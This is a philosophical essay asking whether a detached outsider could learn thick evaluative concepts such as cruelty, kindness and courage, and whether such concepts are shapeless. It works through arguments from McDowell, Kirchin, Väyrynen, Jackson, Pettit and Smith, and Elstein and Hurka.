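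Kirchin agrees that understanding does not require acceptance, though he thinks Sreenivasan is too hard on Hurley and Davidson. He denies that their view commits them to a descriptive equivalent for every thick concept. A weaker version of Davidson's point also seems right. An interpreter who shared no beliefs or concerns with the speakers would have trouble even starting, and Sreenivasan's argument does not depend on such an interpreter succeeding. It shows that an outsider can reject a great many of the insiders' values, which is enough for the middle position.

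### Knowing about acts and knowing about people

The other half of Blomberg's complaint was that grasping a concept's point might be the same as knowing a description. A historian of duelling, for example, may know that gentlemen of a certain period dreaded being thought cowards by their equals. She can state this fact about their psychology without praising or condemning anyone. She could even describe dishonourable conduct as whatever those gentlemen would have scorned in one another when they knew the facts.

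McDowell's argument was not about this kind of description, because nobody could find out what the gentlemen would have scorned without studying their scorn. Williams similarly says that an observer can use the phrase "what they call F" intelligently, but that the phrase is not independent of the locals' own term. So the middle position is at least coherent. The detached outsider knows only about the acts, while the sympathetic outsider also knows about the concerns of the people who judge those acts.

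The sympathetic outsider still has to get from those concerns to a verdict on a new case, and one way is to imagine being an insider. The historian imagines that she is an officer who has just been called a liar at dinner, and that everyone at the table is waiting to see what she will do. She uses her own reactions to work out what the officer would feel bound to do, without having a list of features that all dishonourable acts share. She hasn't accepted the code of honour either, since she doesn't have to act on it when she stops imagining.

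Simulation can go wrong because the historian is still relying on her own reactions. Suppose a servant insults the officer. She may imagine that this would sting even more, and predict a challenge. But gentlemen did not usually fight duels with servants, whom they did not regard as equals. To correct her mistake, she needs to know that honour was largely a matter of standing among equals, which she won't learn by imagining the insult more vividly.

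### Kirchin's anthropologist

Kirchin describes another method, in which an anthropologist starts from a related concept of her own. In his first example, she studies a group that has the concept of taboo, as she does, but applies it to different foods, games and sexual orientations. Some of these applications surprise her, but she knows what it is to treat an act as beyond the pale, which is more serious than merely not allowed, so she can see what the group is doing when it calls a food taboo.

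Kirchin's second group has a stranger concept, which he calls "schmaboo". It resembles taboo, but it does not apply after dark, covers only the activities of physically disabled people, and carries the death penalty. The anthropologist may struggle for a long time to work out whether schmaboo is an odd version of taboo or a different concept. Kirchin thinks she can make progress because she has a general interest in condemning certain people in certain circumstances, and because she already has concepts such as blame, limit and taboo. She does not have to approve of anything the group does with schmaboo.

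This explains how she gets started, but not how she would handle new cases. She can't work out from her own concept of taboo whether schmaboo applies during an eclipse, in a shuttered room at noon, or to a hunter with a broken leg who will walk again in six weeks. If the group thinks the sun takes offence at what it sees, the shuttered room may well be exempt. If the rule protects a market held only by day, the room probably makes no difference. She has to find out which explanation is right, but she can learn what her hosts believe without sharing any of their concerns. The restrictions to daylight and to disabled people, which make schmaboo so strange, are also what a detached outsider would probably notice first.

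Much of the anthropologist's success may therefore depend on something like a theory of the insiders, an organised set of beliefs about what they care about and why. Kirchin doubts she could build such a theory from purely descriptive concepts. A friendly insider might help her describe how the group uses its concept, but she could not be confident of continuing to use it correctly once the insider had left. He thinks concepts such as table, chair, left and right are a poor basis for understanding another society, and he is unsure whether even "forbidden" and "veto" are free of evaluation.

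This makes the descriptive option look worse than it is. An anthropologist can also say that people want, fear or resent something, or feel ashamed of it, and these words seem to describe states of mind without endorsing them. Kirchin could reply that some of these concepts are evaluative too, since he suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" might be. But if noticing a similarity counts as evaluation, the detached outsider has been evaluating all along, and the claim that an outsider needs evaluative concepts is no longer very interesting.

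### Must the outsider care about anything?

People often know what matters to others without caring about it themselves. Someone with no interest in football can know which results will ruin a friend's weekend, and that a draw won't ruin it if their team was losing by two goals at half-time. But this person knows from other parts of life what it is like to hope and be disappointed. The same is true of anthropologists, and presumably of Hare's hard-bitten speaker. Ordinary examples therefore can't show whether knowing other people's concerns is enough by itself, because everyone who knows them also has concerns of their own.

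The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that if thick concepts depend on thin ones, an outsider who can recognise what is good or bad may have some grip on them even without being able to imagine the insiders' outlook. A few general values might therefore help, though more with cruelty than with chastity. Nearly everyone can see something bad in a cruel act, but an outsider who sees nothing bad in sex before marriage would get little help from their own sense of good and bad.

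We can also imagine a scholar who cares only about getting the answers right. She has read everything written about cruelty and has detailed information about each case. Someone asks her whether it was cruel to joke about a friend's singing on the evening after the friend failed an audition. She knows that the friend spent months preparing, that reminders of a fresh failure usually hurt, and that people expect friends not to cause such hurt for a laugh. She concludes that insiders would call the joke cruel, and that they would be right by the standards they apply elsewhere. Nothing in this reasoning seems to require her to mind what happened to the friend.

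The scholar might find it hard to know where to look. An ordinary listener may wince at the joke and immediately think of the audition, while she has to pick the audition out from everything else that happened that week. This could make her slow and unreliable. (Whether people need emotions to notice such things at all is a separate question about moral perception.) But her slowness doesn't show that she must fail in principle, which is what McDowell's argument requires.

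A more serious difficulty arises when the insiders' concerns conflict. In judging how to treat the dying patient, they care about her peace of mind, about honesty, and about not leaving her alone with what she has guessed, but they have no formula for weighing these concerns. The scholar could try to predict their verdict from earlier cases, but she would need to know which of those cases were similar in the ways that matter. She now has the same problem with weighing concerns that the detached outsider had with classifying acts. If no learnable pattern governs how the insiders weigh their concerns, the scholar's theory will eventually predict the wrong verdict.

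Someone with similar concerns can sometimes avoid this problem by imagining the case, seeing which consideration seems weightier, and using that reaction to predict the insiders' judgement. This method is fallible, as the historian found with the servant, but human beings may have nothing better. This is a good practical reason to think that sympathetic outsiders need some concerns of their own. They may not need them in principle, since a sufficiently detailed theory might predict the same reactions in someone else.

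Williams would probably say that the scholar still hasn't grasped the concept's point. She knows that people mind cruelty, but to her this may be a brute fact, like magnets attracting iron. That seems to be a failure of understanding. But if she can sort new cases correctly and recognise insiders' mistakes, she has still mastered the extension of "cruel". An imaginative grasp is more convincing as a requirement for understanding why people mind cruelty than for telling which acts are cruel.

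## Do cruel or kind acts share a pattern that a detached outsider could learn?

### What shapelessness denies

McDowell needs the detached outsider to fail in principle, and the failure would be explained if cruel acts had nothing in common that the outsider could detect. Blackburn called such concepts "shapeless". *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains that a concept's shape is the real resemblance that unites everything falling under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless if no non-evaluative resemblance unites the things it applies to. If cruelty is shapeless, cruel acts still resemble one another in being cruel, but nobody could state that resemblance without evaluating them.

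Shapelessness is the claim that the things that fall under a concept like "cruel" share no non-evaluative similarity at all, whether or not anybody thought the similarity was part of the word's meaning. This is stronger than the claim that "cruel" has no short definition, because a pattern can take a long time to describe, just as a coastline has a shape even though a full description runs to thousands of measurements. It is also stronger than the claim that nobody could work out a descriptive equivalent from the meaning of the word. A crude hedonist thinks that all and only intrinsically good things are pleasant, and may regard this as a discovery about good things, which a competent speaker could deny without confusion. Väyrynen uses this example in *Shapelessness in Context* to argue that shapelessness threatens theories like hedonism only if it is a claim about extensions, the sets of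 things that concepts apply to.

If supervenience is true, cruelty trivially has a descriptive equivalent. Complete non-evaluative descriptions of every possible cruel act and its surroundings, joined with "or", would apply to all cruel acts and nothing else. Nobody could write this list down, and Roberts argues that those who believe in shapelessness should deny that such a string of alternatives is a genuine property. The dispute is over whether the items on the list have anything in common, apart from being on it, that would let someone continue the list.

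### The child and the chocolate

Kirchin tries to show how a concept could apply in ways that no list of features captures. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a young child who desperately wants some, but refusing can be kind if the adult does it because her teeth may rot. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. It might even be kind to give her more than the other children get, though this is unfair, if nothing else will stop her crying and she won't learn bad habits from it. The judgment could change again if she is upset for a trivial reason, if it is her birthday, or if the chocolate reminds her of a relative she hardly ever sees.

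Kirchin uses the term "outrunning" for the idea that, however many kind acts someone has described, a new fact could always make those descriptions a wrong guide to whether the next act is kind.

A very simple rule can produce all these reversals, so they don't show that no rule is at work. Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either switch always reverses the lamp. An electrician could wire 20 switches the same way, so that the lamp is on whenever an odd number of them are up. No particular switch has to be up for the lamp to be on, and every flip changes the result, yet anyone who can count could learn the rule. Kirchin's added facts also seem to have a theme, since nearly all concern how the child will feel, now or later, and why the adult is acting. The outsider would still have to learn how to weigh these facts.

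### How many ways are there of being kind?

Kirchin thinks outrunning requires infinitely many *ways* of being kind. If there were only 5 ways, or even 20,005, diligent people with enough time could in principle list them all, and an outsider could use the list. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, because they could all fall under a few ways of being kind, just as there are infinitely many lines but presumably only a few ways of being a line.

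Kirchin then imagines that people can write infinite lists, so that nobody fails for lack of time or paper. An insider with this ability could turn her understanding of kindness into a complete list of descriptions. An outsider could follow an insider around, writing down the features of whatever the insider calls kind. When the insider leaves, the outsider has a finite list and has to supply the rest. Kirchin allows that the right descriptions might just occur to the outsider, but this would be extraordinary luck and would do little to support the view that thick concepts have descriptive equivalents.

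But an outsider without insight into kindness could look for a rule instead of relying on luck. Someone who had seen 50 sequences of coin tosses with more heads than tails could spot the rule and write down as many more as she liked, even though there are infinitely many. Kirchin's outsider never looks for a rule. When Daniel Elstein suggested that new cases might stop being surprising after enough examples, Kirchin replied that the outsider only records features and cannot tell which ones justify the verdict. She would therefore be surprised each time the insiders' conversation moved on, from teeth to tears and then to what the tears were about.

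That makes the outsider a poor investigator. Without valuing kindness, she could compare cases that differ in a single fact, see which facts change whether an act counts as kind, and guess what those facts have in common. Her guesses will eventually go wrong if kind acts share no non-evaluative pattern, but the comparison with the insider was supposed to help show that there is no such pattern, so it can't assume this.

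Kirchin admits a similar circularity in his own argument. The only evidence that there are infinitely many ways of being kind comes from cases like the chocolate, and he thinks these persuade mainly people who already doubt that kindness has a descriptive equivalent. He therefore defends only the claim that evaluative concepts *could* be shapeless, and rejects the claims that they certainly or probably are. He argues that if there were a descriptive pattern, we could never be sure we had found it, which fits badly with our everyday confidence in calling things kind.

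This more modest argument isn't very strong either, because people are confident about many patterns they can't state. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", usually without knowing any rule about the order of adjectives. Kirchin accepts that following a pattern differs from being able to state it. He concludes only that a long run of examples like the chocolate may put the burden of proof on those who believe in a descriptive pattern.

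### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, use an example much like Kirchin's. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They judge it right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Kirchin suspects from such reversals that there is no descriptive pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be one, and take the reversals to illustrate how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

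1. Two possible worlds that are alike in every natural respect are also alike morally.
2. So each right act has some complete natural description, N1, N2, N3 and so on, that guarantees it is right.
3. The list of these descriptions may be endless, so nobody learns the word "right" by meeting every case on it.
4. People do learn the word from a limited number of cases, and go on to apply it competently to new ones.
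5. They could do this only by latching on to something that the cases have in common.
6. So the natural descriptions of right acts have something in common.

The argument is about "right", but it would apply equally well to "kind" and "cruel", which children also learn from a few examples.

McDowell and Roberts can accept the fifth step, because they think kind acts have kindness in common. They would deny that the learner must have detected a *natural* similarity. But a child learning the word receives only non-evaluative information, such as what people did, what they said and how their faces looked. The same child would presumably give the same verdict on two situations that provided exactly the same information. So the child has acquired some method of getting from this information to verdicts, and that method has to fit inside a finite brain. This makes it hard to believe that there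 is no pattern in the verdicts at all.

However, this doesn't quite prove that cruel acts share a pattern. The child's brain produces the verdicts the child actually gives, including mistaken ones, while the pattern would have to fit only the correct ones. McDowell could add that someone who described the whole process in neurological terms would still not see why these acts belong together. That may be true, but the outsider only has to reproduce the classification, not understand it.

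### Twenty features and two hundred examples

Suppose that whether an act is cruel depends only on the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone suffers, whether the agent knows, and whether the sufferer benefits later. The answers can combine in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, ways. A child who learns from 200 different combinations has seen about 0.02% of them.

What the child can learn from these examples about the other 99.98% depends entirely on which similarities they can detect. A learner who considers every possible way of sorting the combinations learns nothing about the unseen ones, because exactly half of the sortings that agree with the 200 examples count any given unseen combination as cruel.

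With the right assumption, far fewer examples are enough. Suppose some of the 20 switches are connected to the lamp, and flipping any connected switch turns it on or off. Someone who knows this, but doesn't know which switches are connected, can flip each switch once and then predict the lamp correctly for all 1,048,576 settings. Someone who instead assumes, reasonably, that settings which look alike have the same result will do badly, because flipping one connected switch barely changes how the setting looks but always changes whether the lamp is on.

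People who learn "cruel" must therefore have, or develop, a suitable sense of which situations are alike. They may have it simply because they are human, in which case a detached outsider has it too. Or they may acquire it as children by coming to care about the people whom cruelty hurts, in which case the outsider may lack it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument works equally well in both cases, so there could be a pattern that the outsider could not learn.

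### Prototypes and networks

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral principles do not determine whether an act is right or wrong. According to *Shapelessness and predication*, particularists must deny that wrong acts share a natural pattern, because such a pattern would let us codify morality in principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denies that learning from examples requires a kind of similarity that particularists cannot accept.

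He relies on prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it using birds. Typical birds fly and have feathers, but penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers. On this theory, people learn what a typical bird is like, and count other animals as birds if they have enough of the typical properties. They might learn what typical right acts are like in the same way, even if no property is common to all right acts.

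This explains how somebody could learn a concept without a definition, but it gives the outsider a pattern to learn. Having enough of the typical properties could itself be something birds have in common, and an outsider could give each property a score and work out the total needed to count as a bird. Birds are also an awkward example because they all share a common ancestry, which biologists discovered long after people had learned to recognise birds.

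A fixed score for each feature couldn't handle the chocolate example, though, because refusing the child would have to count towards cruelty in one case and towards kindness in another. The staircase lamp has the same problem with only two switches. If having either switch up scores enough to turn the lamp on, having both up scores even more, but the lamp is then off.

An artificial neural network can avoid this problem. It consists of layers of simple units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Units in a middle layer can respond to combinations, such as one switch being up while the other is down, or an adult refusing a child chocolate to protect the child's teeth. Dancy has suggested that networks might help to explain how people learn right from wrong without principles. A network trained on enough cases might classify new ones correctly even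 though nobody, not even its builders, could say what the cases it classifies as cruel have in common.

It is unclear whether such a network would have found a descriptive shape. Its inputs could be entirely non-evaluative, and someone could write down the strength of every connection. Unlike a list of past cases, those numbers could be used to classify new ones, and if the results were reliably correct, the network must have picked up something that cruel acts share. But Väyrynen's definition of shapelessness concerns similarities that are "independently intelligible", and several million connection strengths are hardly intelligible to anyone. A believer in shapelessness could say that the only similarity among the acts is that this network gives the same answer for all of them.

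But shapelessness supports McDowell's premise only if it means that not even a network could represent the pattern. If it means only that there is no similarity a person could grasp, the outsider could still use the network, since he is allowed any instruments. The stronger claim is much harder to believe, because human brains are also finite and seem to represent the pattern.

Training the network on insiders' verdicts is fair, because the detached outsider has always been allowed to observe them. But describing the cases to it in words like "callous" or "bully" would be cheating, since those words already contain some of the insiders' evaluations.

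### Could someone discover the pattern?

Alexander Miller, as Kirchin reports, objects that McDowell argues against the wrong view. Philosophers can believe that "cruel" has a descriptive equivalent without believing that reflection on the word would reveal it. They can look for it through empirical research and moral theory, and reflection alone can't show that the search will fail. Rusting, burning and breathing don't look much alike, but chemists discovered that all three involve oxidation, and cruel acts might turn out to share something equally unexpected.

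Kirchin replies that believers in shapelessness can say that, judging by the cases we know, nobody is likely to find a descriptive equivalent. They needn't claim to have proved this before the research is done. But Kirchin himself finds no independent support for this prediction, so his reply does little to weaken Miller's objection.

Particularists have some evidence for their view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that brilliant philosophers have looked for true moral principles throughout the history of philosophy, and none of their principles has won wide agreement. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short, illuminating formula for right action. It is weaker evidence against a long, complicated formula for cruelty, because few people have looked for one.

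Roberts explains what believers in shapelessness are committed to, but she says there is no knockdown argument for or against it. Her example is tact. It can be tactful to slip away from a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to interrupt someone, which is normally impolite, if they are about to make an embarrassing blunder. Roberts accepts that these acts may have something to do with concern for other people's feelings, as long as this rough description doesn't settle exactly which acts are tactful. An outsider could therefore be right about which acts are tactful much of the time, even if tact is shapeless.

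Roberts also suggests that shapelessness would explain why outsiders fail. It would, but we need separate evidence that they do fail. McDowell's supporters would be arguing in a circle if they used shapelessness to show that outsiders fail and then used that failure to show that evaluative concepts are shapeless.

The outsider's chances of learning the pattern depend heavily on which words count as non-evaluative. Kirchin observes that philosophers rarely say whether the outsider may mention people's intentions, or only limb movements, or only subatomic particles. Roberts assumes that people who share this view of thick concepts will treat even "suffering" as an evaluative notion. Cruelty is then much more likely to be shapeless, but only because the outsider can no longer use the most useful word for describing it. Someone who can't consider suffering would have as much trouble with "anaesthetic"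 as with "cruel".

### Väyrynen's rival explanation

Väyrynen doubts that outrunning has much to do with evaluation. We probably can't say what all painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" describes a sensation and isn't evaluative. He thinks "red" and "horse" are also hard to define in other terms. So if nobody can say what cruel acts share except that they are cruel, the reason may be that most words have no exact equivalent in other words.

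A concept that can't be translated into other terms may still be learnable. People learn "red" from samples, without needing a description that avoids the idea of redness. An outsider might likewise learn "cruel" from examples, as the name of a similarity that no other word expresses. But people can learn "red" this way because they can see colours, and "painful" because they have felt pain. If recognising cruelty requires a comparable sensitivity to what people do to one another, it is an open question whether someone could have that sensitivity without caring about cruelty. Väyrynen removes one reason to expect the outsider to fail, but doesn't show that the outsider would succeed.

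Väyrynen also considers how what a word applies to can vary with context. A redwood has to live far longer than a bumblebee to count as old, so no single age separates old things from the rest. Within a given context, however, anything past a certain age counts as old. He thinks many evaluative words work this way too. On one account he discusses, someone is selfish if they put their own happiness ahead of a sufficiently greater benefit to others.

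Suppose that keeping something from a close friend is selfish if the friend would get at least 10 more units of happiness from it. Ben keeps a concert ticket that gives him 20 units and would have given his friend 35, so he is selfish. Among strangers queuing at the box office, the threshold might be 50, so it would not be selfish of Ben to buy the same ticket, even if the next person in line would also have got 15 more units from it. Each context has a simple non-evaluative pattern, even though the same difference in happiness makes an act selfish in one and not in the other.

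But an outsider who meets a new context, such as two colleagues who used to be friends, needs to know what difference it requires. If only someone who understands what is wrong with selfishness can work this out, the outsider has the same problem as before, but with contexts instead of acts. Väyrynen admits that it is unclear how context determines the extension of such words. His account makes "selfish" easy to apply once the context has set the standard, but the outsider may well find it hard to work out what that standard is.

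### Courageous and funny

Blackburn distinguishes concepts that have a shape, such as courage and cruelty, from concepts that don't, such as "funny". This distinction is attractive because it doesn't treat all evaluative concepts alike. Courage involves facing danger or difficulty, usually for some purpose, so an outsider at least knows where to look for it. But almost anything can be funny, and the same remark may be hilarious the first time and tiresome the next. Funny things seem to have in common mainly that they amuse people, which an outsider who studies only the jokes will miss.

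Cruelty is probably harder for an outsider to learn than Blackburn suggests. Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who says it can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations. She thinks nobody can say what these acts have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. An outsider could suggest that the first three cause distress without helping the person or animal who suffers it, whereas the spinal tap helps the patient. This is a reasonable attempt, but a spinal tap done on a healthy volunteer for medical research doesn't benefit the volunteer and needn't be cruel. The outsider might add that the volunteer consented, but would then have to account for young children, who can't consent. Also, *forgetting* to invite someone probably isn't cruel unless it shows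 how little they matter to the host.

Cruelty nearly always involves suffering or indifference to suffering, and this rough pattern gives an outsider much more to go on than they would have with "funny". It is far less clear whether the exact boundary of cruelty also follows a non-evaluative pattern. Blackburn's division may be a matter of degree, with an outsider getting many more cases wrong for some concepts than for others.

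### What supervenience guarantees a learner

Supervenience means that two things cannot differ evaluatively without also differing non-evaluatively. This does little to help a learner, who will never meet an exact duplicate of a cruel act and can find many differences between any two actual acts. Roberts argues that if tact is shapeless, two acts with all the same non-evaluative properties might not both be tactful, because of something in the context of one of them. To be certain that the same verdict applies to both, one might have to compare everything in the worlds where they take place.

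If a coin toss decided whether each of the 1,048,576 combinations of features was labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", the resulting table would satisfy supervenience, since the same combination would always get the same verdict. But someone who had memorised a million rows would still have only an even chance of guessing the verdict in any other row.

Cruel acts must share some pattern, because children learn the concept from a few examples and mostly agree about new cases. They can do this because they already tend to find the same situations alike. Supervenience leaves open whether someone has to care about suffering to see those similarities.

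## Can a concept be split into description and evaluation and still defeat the outsider?

### Separate parts without a descriptive equivalent

The phrase "good knife" clearly splits into a description, "knife", and an evaluation, "good". But someone who could recognise every knife in a shop and had no idea what people want from a knife could not pick out the good ones, because the description only narrows the search to knives, and the evaluation determines which of them qualify.

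If thick concepts work like this, the detached outsider could fail, as McDowell argues, even if the concepts have separable parts, as Hare argues. Many writers have taken McDowell's argument to show that the description and the evaluation in "courageous" can't be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this follows only if every separable concept has a descriptive equivalent, which is highly controversial. On Hare's own account, thick concepts do have descriptive equivalents, because the description alone settles what a thick word applies to.

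Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that nobody can work out what an interesting thick concept applies to without making some evaluations. They offer two analyses that allow for this while still splitting such concepts into thin evaluation and description. They think Hare's model fits national insults but not "courageous". "Kraut", for example, applies to all Germans and condemns them for being German. Elstein and Hurka also think that cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express beliefs, can split thick concepts, as Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore did.

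Blackburn once defended a model like Hare's, but Kirchin quotes a later passage in which Blackburn says that, as far as he knows, nobody now applies it to "cruel" or "courageous". Blackburn's example there is "pig-headed", which describes someone as firm under pressure from others and criticises them for being unduly firm. People who agree about how firm someone is can still disagree about whether the firmness is excessive, so the description alone doesn't settle who is pig-headed. Blackburn's phrase for the general idea is "evaluation drives extension".

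### Justice with the details left open

One of Elstein and Hurka's analyses leaves part of the description open. On this analysis, to call a distribution "distributively just" is to say that it is good, that it has certain properties as a distribution, and that these properties make any distribution that has them good. The term's meaning does not specify which properties these are.

Suppose Asha and Joe have £900 to divide for a job on which Asha did twice as much work. An egalitarian says that each should get £450. Someone who thinks people should get what they deserve says that Asha should get £600 and Joe £300. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to the egalitarian, and "proportioned to merit, and good for being so" to the other, they would be using different concepts, and each could agree that the other's division was just in the other's sense. But they seem to disagree about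 which division a single concept applies to. On the open analysis, they share that concept and disagree about what makes a distribution good.

The description still rules some things out. Helping a stranger is not distributively just, however good it is, because it isn't a distribution. A division of money is not made just by the generosity of the people who brought it about, because their generosity isn't a property the division has as a distribution. Other cases are vague. A utilitarian might call a distribution just if it leads to the most happiness, and Elstein and Hurka see no settled answer to whether this is a rival view of justice or a way of doing without justice.

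Dancy's objection to analyses of this kind is that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part of a thick concept could always stand alone. Elstein and Hurka can accept this. The descriptive part of "distributively just" applies, on its own, to every distribution, including one in which Joe keeps the whole £900. Its extension therefore differs from that of "just", as the extension of "knife" differs from that of "good knife".

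### Gibbard's feeling and Burton's instances

Dancy had in mind Gibbard's analysis, on which a lewd act warrants a special kind of shocked censure for passing certain limits on sexual display. Elstein and Hurka quote a further condition, that any additional grounds for this feeling must apply specially to sexual displays. Suppose a newspaper prints an intimate photograph of someone without permission. Much of what is wrong with this would be equally wrong if the paper had printed a private diary, so those grounds don't make the publication lewd.

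Elstein and Hurka replace Gibbard's special feeling with "wrong" and regard the result as essentially their own analysis. If "lewd" involves ordinary wrongness, an outsider who already knows what a community thinks wrong, and why, can use that knowledge to understand the word. If it instead involves a feeling that people have only about sexual display, their other moral views may be little help, and the outsider must find out what they think warrants that feeling.

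Stephan Burton proposed a different analysis in 1992. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, to call an act courageous is to say that it is good in at least one respect because of a particular instance of sticking to one's guns at great personal risk. Other instances need not be good, because their goodness depends on details and context that are not part of the word's meaning. An outsider who could spot everyone sticking to their guns at great risk would therefore not yet know which of them were courageous.

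Burton also denies that the good instances share any narrower property, even in principle. Elstein and Hurka hold that there is always some property that all and only the relevant good-making cases have.

### How a descriptive equivalent can return

That commitment may let a detached outsider predict how insiders apply the concept. If equality is what makes distributions good, then "equal" and "distributively just" apply to the same distributions, even though equality is no part of what "just" means. In a village of convinced egalitarians, an outsider could notice that people say "just" whenever the shares are equal, and predict their next verdict without wondering why they value equality.

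So an open analysis shows that the outsider's failure would be no evidence against splitting the concept, but it doesn't ensure that the outsider fails. That depends on whether the things insiders count as good follow a pattern that someone could learn without understanding why insiders value them. Elstein and Hurka add that if nobody can reduce judgements about goodness to principles, nobody can reduce judgements about justice and courage to principles either, because "good" is part of the analysis of both concepts.

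Kirchin doubts that thick concepts get all their unpredictability from thin ones. When an adult refuses to give a child chocolate, the child's teeth and tears seem to bear directly on whether the refusal is kind, without our first asking whether they make it good. Such judgements may feel direct, but people often skip steps that a full explanation would include. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is ill before identifying any of the symptoms that show it.

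### Courage, cruelty and embedded evaluations

For virtue concepts, Elstein and Hurka put a further evaluation inside the description. In their sketch of many cases of courage, an act is courageous if it is good, it involves the agent's accepting harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, and this property makes any act that has it good. The sketch therefore evaluates both the act as a whole and what the act is for, and they call the second evaluation embedded.

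The Spartans at Thermopylae accepted death to defend Greek civilisation against a Persian invasion. Elstein and Hurka think the good of this defence far outweighed the evil of the soldiers' deaths. Someone who resists a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life" risks death for five cents, and is foolhardy rather than courageous. Integrity similarly involves sticking to a significantly good goal despite distractions and temptations. Someone who keeps building up a beer-mat collection while the Nazis rise to power, resisting the temptation to go and fight them, is persistent, but hardly anyone would call that integrity.

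The evaluation embedded in a thick concept has consequences outside that concept. If Greek civilisation was worth dying for, it was also worth supporting in peacetime. An outsider can therefore use evidence McDowell's observer ignores. To find out what a community would call courageous, she can look at the acts its members have already called courageous, and also at what they save up for, mourn, and teach their children to protect.

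Hilary Putnam used cruelty to argue against analyses that split thick concepts. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Yet it may be extremely cruel to debauch a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent, even if the person never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that the surgeons neither wanted the pain for its own sake nor were indifferent to it. To cover the young person's case, they replace "pain" with "evil", so that cruelty involves causing some evil from desire for it or indifference to it. The loss of a great talent can be such an evil.

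This also helps with the dying patient whose family keeps the truth from her. People who think deception is bad for her even if she never discovers it have one more harm to consider than people who think only her distress matters. They may therefore find the silence cruel in cases where the others don't, provided they also think the family is indifferent to how it affects her.

### One duel, several verdicts

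Suppose a guest calls an officer a liar at dinner, and the officer challenges him to a duel with pistols, accepting a serious risk of death. On the embedded analysis, whether the officer is courageous depends on what he stands to gain and how much it is worth.

His fellow officers think a man who lets such an insult pass has lost something more important than his life, so they call the challenge courageous. His sister calls him foolhardy, because she thinks the good opinion of people who would shun him over a remark at dinner is worth about as much as the robber's nickel. She and the officers may agree about the insult, the odds, and the steadiness of his hand.

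Now suppose he refuses to fight because he won't kill a man over a word, though he knows he will lose his friends and probably his career. His sister can say that he has accepted a real harm for the sake of a greater good, and that refusing was courageous. The officers, who value honour above both men's lives, will probably call him a coward.

The duel also shows a weakness in the formula, which compares the goal only with the harm to the agent. If the officer is an excellent shot facing a harmless drunk, his own risk may be small enough for a fairly modest gain to outweigh it, and the drunk's death isn't counted. Elstein and Hurka's informal explanation does better. Under that explanation, accepting harm is courageous when the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against, and the other man's life is surely a reason against. But some people would still want to call the duel brave and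 wrong, which this stricter comparison makes difficult.

Elstein and Hurka leave open whether the goal must really be good or whether the agent need only believe, through no fault of their own, that it is. If blameless belief is enough, the sister could call her brother courageous while thinking his honour worthless, provided she doesn't blame him for believing what everyone around him taught him. This version seems closer to how people talk, since they often call soldiers on the wrong side brave. But it also requires the outsider to know which mistaken beliefs the insiders excuse.

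### Kyle's expanded concepts

Brent Kyle's *The Expansion View of Thick Concepts* (2019) proposes that thick concepts are expanded versions of thin ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains expansion with the sentence "Chuck is ready", which can mean that he is ready for work in one context and ready to party in another. Similarly, "kind" might mean something like good to someone as an end, and "courageous" might mean faithful to a good cause despite risk. If Rita brings her sick colleagues soup only for the credit, she may do them good, but she is not being good to them as an end.

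Unlike the analyses of Burton and of Elstein and Hurka, Kyle's doesn't include any claim that one property *makes* something good. But it has the same consequence for the outsider, who can't tell which risky acts are courageous without knowing which causes are good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that many reckless acts would fit Kyle's rough formula for courage, which is being true to a good cause despite risk. A volunteer who drives through a storm at night to deliver blankets that nobody needs before Friday fits it. Elstein and Hurka's formula excludes this case, since delivering blankets early is not worth a life. Kyle offers his formula only as an approximation and could add a similar comparison of the goal with the risk.

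### What the analyses leave out

Inseparabilists, who think that thick concepts have no separate parts, object that these analyses leave the crucial features unspecified. Kirchin suspects that with so much left open, nobody could confidently apply the concept without already understanding how its description and evaluation fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related problem for Burton. Something has to determine which details of a risky act matter, and if we can identify them only by asking whether the act was courageous, the analysis is circular.

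This is less of a problem for embedded evaluations. The officer's sister has a view about the value of honour that doesn't depend on any view about courage. An inseparabilist could reply that the kind of goodness relevant to courage differs from the kind relevant to integrity, and that we recognise each kind only by using the corresponding thick concept. Elstein and Hurka point out that this would be odd, because someone might know that Greece was worth dying for and still have to find out whether it was worth staying loyal to when the Persians offered money.

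They are right about Greece, but the connection doesn't always hold. Many people admire a mountaineer's courage without believing that the summit is worth a life or that anyone should help pay for the expedition. So the reasons people accept as good enough for a courageous risk may differ somewhat from what they count as good elsewhere.

An inseparabilist could also say that even someone who knew which goals were good would need some further evaluative judgement to recognise integrity. Elstein and Hurka answer that the open part of the description can leave room for such judgements, and ask why we should think any others are needed. This answer is hard to refute, but partly because it allows so much. If every leftover judgement can go into the open part, no example will count against the analysis, and the analysis will tell us less about the concept.

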